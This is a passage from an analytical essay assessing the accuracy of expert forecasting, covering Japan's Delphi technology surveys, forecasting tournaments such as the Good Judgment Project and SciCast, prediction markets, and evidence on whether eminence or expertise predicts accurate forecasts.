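| 1st (1971) | 644 | 2,482 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 656 | 1,316 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
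| 3rd (1982) | 800 | 1,727 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 1,071 | 2,007 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 1,149 | 2,385 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

In 2009, twelve panels that NISTEP had set up for its ninth survey rechecked all five earlier surveys and concluded that about 70% of the topics had come at least partly true. Supporters of the surveys usually quote this figure. In the twenty-year checks, the share that had come at least partly true fluctuated between 64% and 84%, but the share that had come fully true fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%.

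The institute attributes the fall partly to a change in the topics. Later surveys asked more about basic understanding and about widespread use, and assessors often mark topics about widespread use as only partly realised. The two kinds of topic together grew from 20% of the first survey to 33% of the fifth. This shift is too small to explain the whole fall, because even if no topic of either kind had ever come fully true, it would have lowered the rate only from 28% to about 23%.

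A bigger change is that the surveys nearly stopped including topics that the experts expected to come true soon, which fell from 24% of the first survey to less than 2% of the fifth. Even this change could explain the whole fall only if nearly nine in ten of the short-term topics, and fewer than one in ten of the others, had come fully true. Both changes probably contributed, and the assessors of 2009 may also have been stricter than those of 1989.

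The assessors weren't strict about partial realisation, though. Yokoo gives thirteen examples of topics from the fifth survey that arrived more than five years early, and the assessors had marked all of them "partially realised". One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which the experts had expected in 2017. Another was that human efforts would help bring the earth's heat budget into balance, which they had expected in 2016. It is hard to see what part of the heat budget topic had been realised by 2009.

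### How far off were the dates?

An average error can't be calculated without comparing forecast and actual years, but a rough check is possible for the fifth survey. Yokoo gives the usual forecast as 15 to 20 years ahead, so about half of the topics should have arrived by 2009 if the experts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. The strict count is 10%, which would mean they were far too optimistic, while the generous count is 68%, which would mean they were somewhat pessimistic. The official figures therefore don't show which way the experts were wrong.

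Topics that recur from survey to survey are more informative. In 1977 the experts expected a way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. The next three surveys moved the date to 1999, 2002 and 2007 (the earlier date where two panels differed), and the ninth survey, in 2009, moved it to 2023. In each of these five surveys, the expected date was 14 to 17 years away. Experts in 1971 expected integrated traffic control for big cities by 1983, and experts in 1992 expected a similar system in 2003.

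The experts also forecast some advances far too late. In the sixth survey they expected scientists to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell in 2015. In February 1997, just after they answered, a Scottish team announced that it had already done so with Dolly the sheep. Yokoo concludes that Delphi surveys are poor at predicting sudden advances. In the fifth survey, 46 life-science topics had forecast dates after 2010, and the assessors judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009.

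The surveys were most accurate about what people would want from computer networks. In 1971 the experts expected a worldwide real-time system for booking travel and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. The surveys were less accurate about the technology that would provide such services. The fifth survey's panel expected ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to link almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. These forecasts would have helped a ministry decide whether to prepare for online services, but not which network to build.

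*Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, which NISTEP published in August 2023, found that about 70% of the topics it assessed from the surveys of the 1990s had come about fully or in part, about the same share as in earlier evaluations. The Institute for Future Engineering did the work under contract to NISTEP. It assessed 1,596 topics from the sixth and seventh surveys, together with topics from the fifth that earlier assessors had marked as not realised. Its staff first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent the topics they couldn't settle to NISTEP's network of experts. People with experience of foresight exercises made the final decisions.

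Collecting evidence first is a clear improvement. But in every evaluation the judges came from the community that designs and answers the surveys, and they knew what the experts had predicted. A better test would have outside judges assess the forecast topics mixed with plausible ones that nobody had forecast, without knowing which were which.

### Britain's programme and the review of 42 surveys

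Britain ran a large Delphi survey in 1994 as part of its Technology Foresight Programme. Fredrik Brandes compared the experts' estimates with later events in *The UK technology foresight programme* (2009) and found the estimates too optimistic about timing. This fits the strict reading of the Japanese results.

National surveys have moved away somewhat from the 1964 design. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) checked such surveys against six steps for a sound Delphi process. The surveys averaged about 2,000 participants and had up to about 450 items. Their organisers differed from those of ordinary, smaller Delphi studies in whether they asked respondents for reasons and how they summarised those reasons for the next round. Belton and colleagues suspect political motives, because a government may want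 to show that it consulted widely.

Respondents can't write reasons for 450 answers, so a very large survey tends to become an opinion poll that they take twice. An expert who knows why the others are wrong then has no way to explain it to them.

Large numbers of respondents also add less than they seem to. If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of independent judges never gives more than two, however large the panel. With a correlation of 0.1, two thousand respondents are equivalent to about ten independent judges. Anonymity stops experts from deferring to a chair, but their shared training can still correlate their errors.

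Respondents are also spread thinly across topics. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) reports that 4,309 people answered the first round of Japan's tenth survey, but the average topic received 64 answers. About six in ten of those came from people who rated their own knowledge of the topic as low. These figures don't show whether more expert respondents would have forecast any better.

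### Experiments that compare methods

National surveys have no comparison group, so the evidence that Delphi beats a meeting comes from experiments. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They were also more accurate than a simple average of people's separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. The second result matters more to a ministry that has already decided against a meeting, because it suggests that the later rounds are worth paying for.

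These counts of studies don't show how much more accurate Delphi was. The first count also depends on which studies are included. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed two studies that had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates, and the count fell to three against one.

Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania. They formed 44 groups, most with four to six members, and assigned eleven to each of four methods. Some groups met and agreed on answers. The "nominal groups" made private estimates, discussed them, and then estimated privately again. The Delphi groups exchanged numbers and comments anonymously by computer. In the prediction markets, participants traded contracts whose prices served as the group's estimate. Every group answered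 the same ten factual questions, all of which had percentages as answers.

None of the eight specialists who gave their expectations before the experiment thought meetings would beat any of the other methods. Overall, the four methods did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Delphi did better than meetings on two questions and equally well on eight. The markets did worse than meetings on three questions and better on none. Delphi was also more accurate than the average of separate estimates, which supports Rowe and Wright's second count. The students preferred talking in person and liked the markets least.

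This is weak evidence against meetings, but the experiment was also an easy test for them. Students who have just met have no chair to defer to, so one of the main faults that Delphi is meant to cure was largely absent. Graefe and Armstrong also chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, which removed the main benefit that committees claim. The students were estimating existing facts, not forecasting. A field experiment in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* used long-term forecasting problems and found that the markets and Delphi performed equally well.

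### Sackman's critique and the replies

The harshest attack on Delphi came from RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) compared the usual practice with the standards social scientists apply to experiments, sampling and test design. He concluded that Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice". He wanted organisations to stop using it, except as an informal aid to thinking, until experiments had shown that it worked. In the meantime, he wanted them to hire social scientists trained in measurement and use properly designed questionnaires.

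Peter Goldschmidt replied in 1975 that many Delphi studies were poor, but that it was a mistake to judge the method by its bad applications. Joseph Coates argued the same year that Delphi was a last resort for problems without adequate theory or data, and that it was valuable because it made people examine their assumptions. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from an international research institute in Austria, offers a related defence of long-range forecasts in general, proposing to judge them by how well they separate genuine from avoidable uncertainty.

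The review of 42 surveys gives reason to doubt that the large official surveys were among the good applications, which weakens Goldschmidt's reply. Coates's reply concedes a lot, since a method that mainly makes its participants think is of limited use to a minister who wants to know when a technology will arrive. Sackman's demand for experiments was fair, and later experiments partly met it. They indicate that small groups that exchange reasons have a modest advantage, but most national surveys don't work that way.

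### Learning or conformity?

Delphi answers usually move closer together between rounds. This can happen without the forecast improving, though organisers tend to present it as progress. If the five experts in the committee example, whose dates ran from 2030 to 2050, each moved halfway towards their median of 2035, the panel would look more certain because the range would halve, but the median would still be 2035.

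The forecast improves only if the people who are wrong move more than those who are right. If the two experts with the latest dates, 2040 and 2050, know of a technical obstacle and explain it, the other three might move to 2040, which would move the median to 2040 too. Delphi's inventors hoped for this kind of learning, which depends on the explanation.

Yokoo and Koshiba tracked how respondents to Japan's tenth survey changed their answers between September and October 2014, after seeing a summary of the first round. Of those who answered both times, 85% kept their date for when a topic would become technically possible, about 11% moved towards the most common answer, and 5% moved away from it. These changes narrowed the range for 38% of topics. The median date became later for 16% of topics and earlier for 8%.

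Several details look more like conformity than learning. About 12% of those who had first answered "don't know" switched to "it will happen", as did 8% of those who had said it would not. Only about one in a thousand went from "it will happen" to "it will not". Answers also settled on round numbers. Many respondents ended up putting exactly five years between a technology becoming possible and people using it, and they are unlikely to have learned anything in a month that would justify the same gap for so many technologies. Some of the changes may still have been sensible, because a person who knows little about a topic has good reason to give weight to 64 other answers.

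Part of the apparent change between rounds came from respondents dropping out. Only 45% of the first-round respondents came back for the second round, compared with more than 80% in earlier surveys. Those who came back had tended to give later dates in the first round than those who left, and the gap between the two groups was larger than the difference between the overall results of the two rounds. An organiser who compared only the two published medians could easily mistake the effect of dropout for people changing their minds.

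Gordon and Helmer acknowledged the risk in 1964, writing that feedback exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority views. In one case the last round made their forecast worse. The middle half of the third-round answers on when a machine would score above 150 on IQ tests ran from 1985 to 2025, which includes the right date. After the final round, which used slightly clearer wording, the range was 1984 to 2000, and they presented this as a successful convergence.

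In a similar case in Japan, a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents to a national survey suggested in comments that such materials might come early. Yokoo and Koshiba report that these comments could not affect the combined result. Partly to avoid losing such views, NISTEP based its main analysis of the tenth survey on the first round, before any feedback. It kept two rounds for the eleventh and twelfth.

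Researchers could now use the tenth survey to test which round was more accurate. NISTEP has published the results of both rounds, and the first-round median date for technical feasibility was 2025 or earlier for 865 of the 932 topics, so nearly all the forecasts are due.

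## The case for scored forecasting tournaments, and their record

The organisers of a forecasting tournament routinely check every forecast, so nobody has to decide twenty years later whether a topic was "partly realised". Advocates think this also improves the forecasts. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, so forecasters no longer benefit from vague wording or false confidence.

According to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) in *Forecasting Tournaments*, tournaments are also level playing fields that reveal which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate, and on which topics. A Nobel laureate and a junior official answer the same questions and are scored the same way. A minister who has paid for 300 forecasts can check how many of the events rated 80% likely happened, and a parliamentary committee can repeat the calculation after she has left office. Neither ALPAC nor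 Japan's surveys left a record that allows such a check.

A leaderboard can weaken the incentive to forecast honestly, because it rewards rank rather than average score. Suppose a forecaster is just behind the leader with one question left, and both believe the event has a 60% chance. If both say 60%, she stays second. If she says 100%, her expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, but she has a 60% chance of gaining 0.16 on the leader and taking first place. Organisers can reduce the temptation by ranking people over many questions or by paying everyone the same.

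### How a tournament runs

The organisers write questions about something that worries the client, each with a resolution criterion. One question in the tournament described below asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and it listed the kinds of departure that counted. He resigned in November 2011.

Forecasters choose questions, enter a probability for each, and can change it until the question closes. The score is usually an average over the days the question was open, which rewards people for being right early. Suppose a question runs for 100 days and the event then happens. A forecaster who says 40% for the first 60 days and 80% for the last 40 scores 0.36 on the early days and 0.04 on the late ones, for an average of about 0.23. If she had left her forecast at 40%, she would have scored 0.36.

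Forecasters choose which questions to answer, so organisers tend to rank them by a relative score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question.

Tournament organisers need a second season to see whether the leaders stay ahead, because a high rank in the first may be luck. If 2,000 people guessed ten coin tosses, about two would get all ten right and top the table without any skill. Organisers also have to combine the individual forecasts into one for the client, often by giving more weight to people with better records and by extremising, which means moving the combined probability further from 50%.

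### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, asked five university-based teams to forecast world events and scored them all the same way. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions.

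The team built experiments into the contest, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the first two seasons. The project started with 2,246 people in the first season and 1,648 in the second, with 199 questions in all. Participants had to hold a degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, 83% were men, and the average age was 36. They were not ordinary members of the public, though enthusiasts sometimes describe them that way. They received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

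Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, puts the project's margin over the rival teams at between 35% and 72%. The company has an obvious interest in reporting a large margin, but it also reports that IARPA ended the competition after the second season because the lead was so big, and funded only this team for the remaining two years.

The team randomly assigned people to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute training module that taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others worked in online teams of up to 15 (25 in the first season). The first superforecasters were the top 2%, 60 people, whom the project put in five elite teams of twelve at the end of the first season.

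The table gives average Brier scores in the second season for forecasts made at different stages of a question. The original figures run from 0 to 2, so they are halved here to match the scale used so far. (The match is only approximate, because some questions had more than two possible answers.)

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
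| Individuals, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Forty-five minutes of training lowered the error scores of people working alone by about 8%, which is a large effect for so little training. It helped teams less, and in the first week of a question trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. Teamwork mattered more than training. The superforecasters were well ahead of everyone else at every stage, and were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last. A government would care most about that comparison, because a forecast made in the last week usually comes too late to act on.

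In the first season, some people worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, much like respondents in the second round of a large national Delphi survey. They were more accurate than people who could not see others' forecasts. Members of teams, who could also exchange reasons and news articles, were more accurate still. This supports the view that feedback helps and that sharing reasons helps further. But these scores measure individual accuracy, whereas a client buys the combined forecast, which does not improve when people merely copy the crowd.

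### Skill, luck and effort

Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the top 60 fell back towards the average in their second season, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. That is strong evidence for skill, but it is impossible to tell from the design how much of the lead came from choosing the right people. The project moved its best performers into elite teams all at once, gave them a flattering title, and kept no comparison group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams, and answering 95 questions instead of 61.

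In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers (2015) concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created. A ministry that hired a few of them but had each work alone, without colleagues to debate or a leaderboard to compete on, might well get less accurate forecasts than it expected.

Every group, including the superforecasters, was somewhat overconfident. Across the first two seasons, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. One question was whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean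 coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone, although the teams' reasoning seems sound.

The bigger limitation for technology foresight is that the questions concerned leaders, treaties, conflicts and economies, and stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Skill at judging whether a prime minister will still be in office in January may not carry over to judging in which decade a laboratory technique will spread. Advocates can fairly reply that only short questions produce enough results to tell skill from luck.

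### Did they beat the intelligence analysts?

The most repeated claim about the project is that its forecasters beat professional analysts, who could read classified reports, by about 30%. But the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, while the project's figure came from its best statistical method for combining forecasts. The gap could therefore come from the forecasters themselves, from the way their answers were combined, or from both. A fair test would give both groups the same questions and combine their answers in the same way.

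In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) studied forecasts closer to analysts' everyday work. They compared 99 forecasts from analysts' written reports with those of a prediction market open to staff from across an intelligence community. The market was more accurate. However, the reports expressed their forecasts in words, so readers first had to convert the phrases into probabilities, which may have introduced some of the error. Both groups also worked in intelligence, so the study is better evidence for using scored numerical forecasts instead of written ones than for using amateurs instead of professionals.

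### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, a variant of the tournament, people trade instead of filling in a form. Green and colleagues give the example of a contract that pays $1 if Britain withdraws more than half of its troops from Iraq by the end of 2007, and nothing otherwise. If the last trade was at 22 cents, the market's probability is 22%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

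A market with few traders has a problem, because someone who wants to buy may find nobody to sell. Many forecasting markets solve this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a trade. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) explains the principle, which is to apply a scoring rule to one forecaster after another. In the commonest version, a trader who moves the probability from p to q receives

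b × ln(q/p) if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not,

where b sets the size of the stakes. With b at 100, moving the probability from 50% to 60% gains about 18 points if the event happens and loses about 22 if it does not. Someone who believes 60% expects to gain 2 points from this, and would expect less from moving to any other figure. So the market rewards honesty just as the Brier score does, but pays each person only for improving on the forecast already there.

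Green and colleagues preferred Delphi to prediction markets, partly because many people find it hard to turn what they know into a price. Traders also have no reason to explain themselves, and some have a reason to manipulate the price. Markets can also offend people. The US defence research agency DARPA planned one on events such as terrorist attacks and regime changes in the Middle East, and had to cancel it a day after announcing it. But an internal market at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts in six of eight cases. In 2007 Green and colleagues knew of no evidence on which method was more accurate.

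Besides Graefe and Armstrong's student experiment, there is now a little more evidence comparing forecasting methods. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether published social science findings would hold up when the studies were repeated. The markets were right on 75 of 103 findings, and simple surveys of the forecasters were right on 68. That difference is small, and the surveys had no second round, as a Delphi survey would.

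RAND has compared Delphi directly with a forecasting crowd on whether China would be able to make advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips. The Delphi group was slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of the RAND report. But in RAND's *China's lithography leap*, the crowd had only two questions to answer, and one has a deadline in January 2030, which leaves one settled question, too few to show which method is better.

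### SciCast, the test on technology itself

IARPA paid for a much larger test, its ForeST programme on forecasting science and technology, which ran from June 2013 to June 2015. George Mason University built a prediction market for it called SciCast. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, the aim was for about 10,000 experts to forecast roughly 1,000 events a year. Researchers drew some of the questions from patterns in scientific papers and patents, so that the list would not depend wholly on a committee's ideas.

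SciCast was also a combinatorial market, which let traders link questions. A trader could say that a drug had a 70% chance of approval if its current trial succeeded and 5% if it failed. Once the trial's result was known, the market would update the probability of approval automatically. This is an advantage in forecasting technology, where one advance often depends on another.

The project met its target for users but not for questions. George Mason University (2015) counted more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day. That is an average of one forecast per question every four days and one per user every seven weeks. People played mainly for points. Small payments for taking part produced large bursts of activity, while badges and thank-you notes had very little effect.

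IARPA reported that independent testing had found SciCast more accurate than existing benchmarks by "up to 40%". This is the best public figure for a scored tournament on technology, but it is a poor one, because "up to" describes the most favourable comparison and IARPA's summary doesn't name the benchmarks or give an average. Readers therefore can't tell whether SciCast beat the unweighted average of people's opinions, which would be useful to know, or only a coin toss.

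Forecasts about technology can be hard to score. When George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) announced the launch of the SciCast market, the market gave a little over 50% to Amazon using drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017. In December 2016 Amazon delivered a parcel by drone in England, in a trial with two customers. Whether that counts as commercial delivery depends on the question's exact wording. Another question asked what the consumer version of Google Glass would cost at release. Google stopped selling the prototype in January 2015 and never released a consumer version.

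SciCast lost its main funding when IARPA's programme ended, and it closed before the drone question was settled. The organisers expected to reopen in the autumn of 2015 with a new sponsor, but none had appeared by January 2016, according to the encyclopedia entry *SciCast*. Because questions could not outlast the funding, even the one large tournament about technology tested only forecasts of two years or less.

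### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

Governments have also run tournaments for their own use. Britain launched Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts within a year. They could use only public information. About 200 took part regularly, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. The British government has said much less about how accurate the forecasts were.

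RAND's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* shows that Cosmic Bazaar was still running in 2023, when it shared questions on artificial intelligence, biofuels and the future of the internet with an American platform. Its current status is unclear. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, the British government body responsible for it, lists "crowd forecasting initiatives" among its current work but doesn't name any.

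The American platform has closed. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, became INFER at the University of Maryland in 2022, and moved to RAND in February 2024. In May 2025, RAND still hoped to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). It is now a read-only archive, where RAND gives no reason for the closure. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts and gave written reasons for about nine in ten, so a tournament can give its client reasoning as well as numbers. However, the platform scored only 298 of the 409 questions it published.

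Foretell's founders knew from the start that questions precise enough to score can miss what a policymaker wants to know, such as whether China and the United States are drifting apart. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) proposed linking large scenarios to small questions by describing several possible futures and choosing measurable signs of each, such as the volume of trade between the two countries or the size of Pentagon grants for AI research. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) reported their early finding that the most likely futures were those with rising tension and rising Pentagon spending on AI.

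This is a sensible approach, but it leaves the hard judgement, what the answers mean, unscored. One Foretell question, RAND's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020), asked what share of the revenue of the leading makers of chip-making equipment would come from China in 2021. It drew 84 forecasts from 63 people. A high share could mean that China depended heavily on foreign machines, or that it was stocking up so as to depend on them less. Somebody would still have to decide which, even if every forecast had earned a perfect Brier score of zero.

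RAND now recommends forecasting as a complement to established techniques such as scenario planning, rather than a replacement for them (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*).

### Who reads the forecasts?

RAND's own researchers were among the main readers in the platform's last years. RAND (2024) lists teams working on Russian propaganda in Germany, Chinese lithography and security in Africa, as well as an unnamed government client that wanted forecasts about the world's trouble spots. The platform asked its crowd 124 questions that year, and its 50 selected "Pro" forecasters consistently beat the rest, which fits the Good Judgment Project's results. However, RAND describes the use of the forecasts almost entirely in the future tense, saying for example that the lithography forecasts "will help inform proposed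 policy actions". It doesn't describe a decision that changed because of the forecasts.

People dispute whether any such decision exists. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market site Manifold argues that philanthropists connected with effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and can't point to decisions that it demonstrably improved. He adds that real-money markets now turn over about $500 billion a year, much of it in bets on basketball players and the price of bitcoin.

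In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, responds that the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and reached senior American security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In his clearest public example, a large grant-maker called for research proposals on better AI tests partly because of forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. He concedes that fitting forecasts to decision-makers' needs remains a big challenge.

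Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for the lack of public examples, since an intelligence agency is unlikely to announce that a forecast changed its mind. But the one example available to outsiders is modest and involves a charity, not a government. *Toward New Horizons* and the ALPAC report led to large shifts in public funding, though neither gave any probabilities. Tournaments have much stronger evidence of accuracy than such committee reports, at least over a few months, but there is much less evidence that governments act on their forecasts.

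Forecasts will probably get cheaper. In a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, 173 AI systems answered questions alongside professional human forecasters. The humans still did better, but the gap had almost closed. A ministry may soon be able to get forecasts on hundreds of questions a week without recruiting a crowd, though someone will still have to write questions whose answers are useful.

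## Whether eminence or expertise predicts accuracy

Governments appoint eminent people partly because they expect them to be right more often than others. The argument for this is that the people a field most admires know the most about it, and that knowledge improves forecasts. If both premises are true, a ministry can pick forecasters from a list of prize-winners without testing them.

But reputation could be a poor guide to accuracy even if both premises are true. Suppose reputation correlates with knowledge at 0.5, and knowledge correlates with accuracy at 0.4. If reputation is connected to accuracy only through knowledge, the correlation between reputation and accuracy is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so reputation would account for only 4% of the variation in accuracy.

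### Famous experts

Before the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years checking experts' forecasts about politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 experts commented or advised on these subjects for a living. According to Collins's notes on the book (*Expert Political judgment*), each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the three.

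The experts made some 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. (The Journal of Accountancy gives the total as 82,361, presumably because it counts the three outcomes separately.) The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Collins notes that the experts did beat a group of undergraduates, although people often retell the result as a finding that experts know nothing. Among the experts, neither long experience nor working on the subject of the question made a difference to accuracy.

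CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that more famous experts made worse predictions and that more confident experts were less reliable. Tetlock attributes this to the media, which look for confident experts because audiences like confidence. The experts then profit from the attention. Experts who explained most events with one big theory, which probably also makes them easier to put on television, did worse than chance. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them did better than chance and sometimes beat the simple rule.

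This is good evidence against choosing forecasters for their media profile. It is weaker evidence against eminent committees, because an academy nominates people admired by their colleagues, who can judge their work, and because Tetlock's questions were about elections, wars and growth rates, not technology.

### Experts whom other experts admire

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested directly whether colleagues' regard predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in subjects such as public health, quarantine, weeds and frogs. Each group ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and each other to answer questions about the subject. They then answered five to ten factual questions,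 usually discussed the group's answers, and answered again in private.

The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Publications and qualifications were less consistently related to the ratings. People's self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), even in groups where most members had only just met.

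The ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation between people's ratings and the accuracy of their answers after discussion ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 across the workshops, where a positive figure means that higher-rated people were more accurate. None of the six correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status can't identify the accurate people, and that the only way to find them is to test everyone.

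That conclusion is a little too strong. In groups of 13 to 25 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Five of the six correlations were positive, though one only barely, and their weighted average is about 0.2, the same as in the invented example above. So people admired by their colleagues are probably slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify choosing one person over another.

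In most workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as that of its most admired member, or more so. The admired member's answers seem to come from before the discussion, which would favour the group. But average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops, so a government would probably gain more from letting its experts compare answers than from finding more distinguished experts.

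The study asked about existing facts. Reputation should predict accuracy better for these than for forecasts, because answering a factual question in one's own field depends more on knowledge. The weak result therefore counts mostly against the first premise. Experience and reputation are easy to see, and people mistake them for ability. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out the danger of letting peers nominate the experts, because an astrologer can reason consistently, and perhaps eloquently, without ever being right.

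### Knowledge helps up to a point

The evidence for the second premise is better, at least for people who start with little knowledge. Tetlock's undergraduates did worse than his experts. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, analysed Japan's fifth technology survey, whose respondents included both specialists and people who knew less about the topics. They concluded that groups made up only of experts would make the survey more reliable.

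However, they can't have shown that experts' dates were more accurate, because very few of the 1992 survey's forecasts had come due by 1997. Experts might give more consistent answers than other people and still all be wrong in the same direction. Wise's study of American predictions did compare forecasts with outcomes and found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy.

An organiser who wants knowledgeable respondents needs a way to identify them. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, considered four characteristics of Delphi panellists: their own rating of their expertise, an objective measure of it, their confidence, and how desirable they found the events. These were not equally useful for choosing a panel. Japan's surveys ask respondents to rate their own knowledge, which is easy to do,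 but people who rate themselves highly may not score well on an objective test.

Tetlock's results are consistent with all this if some knowledge improves accuracy a lot but further knowledge adds very little. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who writes in a summary of Tetlock's book that accuracy falls with confidence, renown and, "beyond a certain point, depth of knowledge".

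One likely reason is that a technology's future depends on much besides the technology. Someone who knows nothing about fusion may believe a press release about when fusion power will reach the grid. An engineer who has read widely will give a better forecast because they know which problems remain unsolved. A Nobel laureate in plasma physics knows far more than the engineer, but most of the extra knowledge has no bearing on whether parliament will pay for the next reactor or how cheap solar power will become.

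Another reason is that experts get little practice at forecasting. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters learn from experience because they see the result within days. A physicist who forecast in 1990 that fusion would arrive by 2020 would have waited thirty years for the result. Even clear results may not teach experts much. Tetlock's experts showed hindsight bias, remembering their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. Larrick and Feiler add that people can learn from experience only when the task is predictable.

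Subject knowledge and forecasting skill are partly separate, and people can make up for a lack of one with the other. This may be why the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on questions asked in 2022.

### People with something to gain

The argument for eminence also depends on people who know the answer giving it honestly, and people close to a technology often have reasons not to. A researcher who forecasts a breakthrough within five years strengthens her next grant application, and a company founder who does the same may raise money more easily. Interests can also make people too pessimistic. A professional translator asked about machine translation in 1966 had good reason to hope it would fail.

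There is little direct evidence that insiders are too optimistic. RAND's 1964 space panel and Britain's 1994 experts both expected developments too early, but these results don't separate insiders from outsiders. People with nothing to gain also underestimate delays. A proper test would put the same questions to people who work on a technology and to equally knowledgeable people who don't, then compare both sets of answers with what happened.

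In February 2026, LEAP published a survey asking when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, although they had the most to lose. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that many of them thought the test favoured AI, so an early win would mean little. This is a reasonable reading of their comments, but it also suits Good Judgment's commercial interests, since the company sells superforecasters' predictions.

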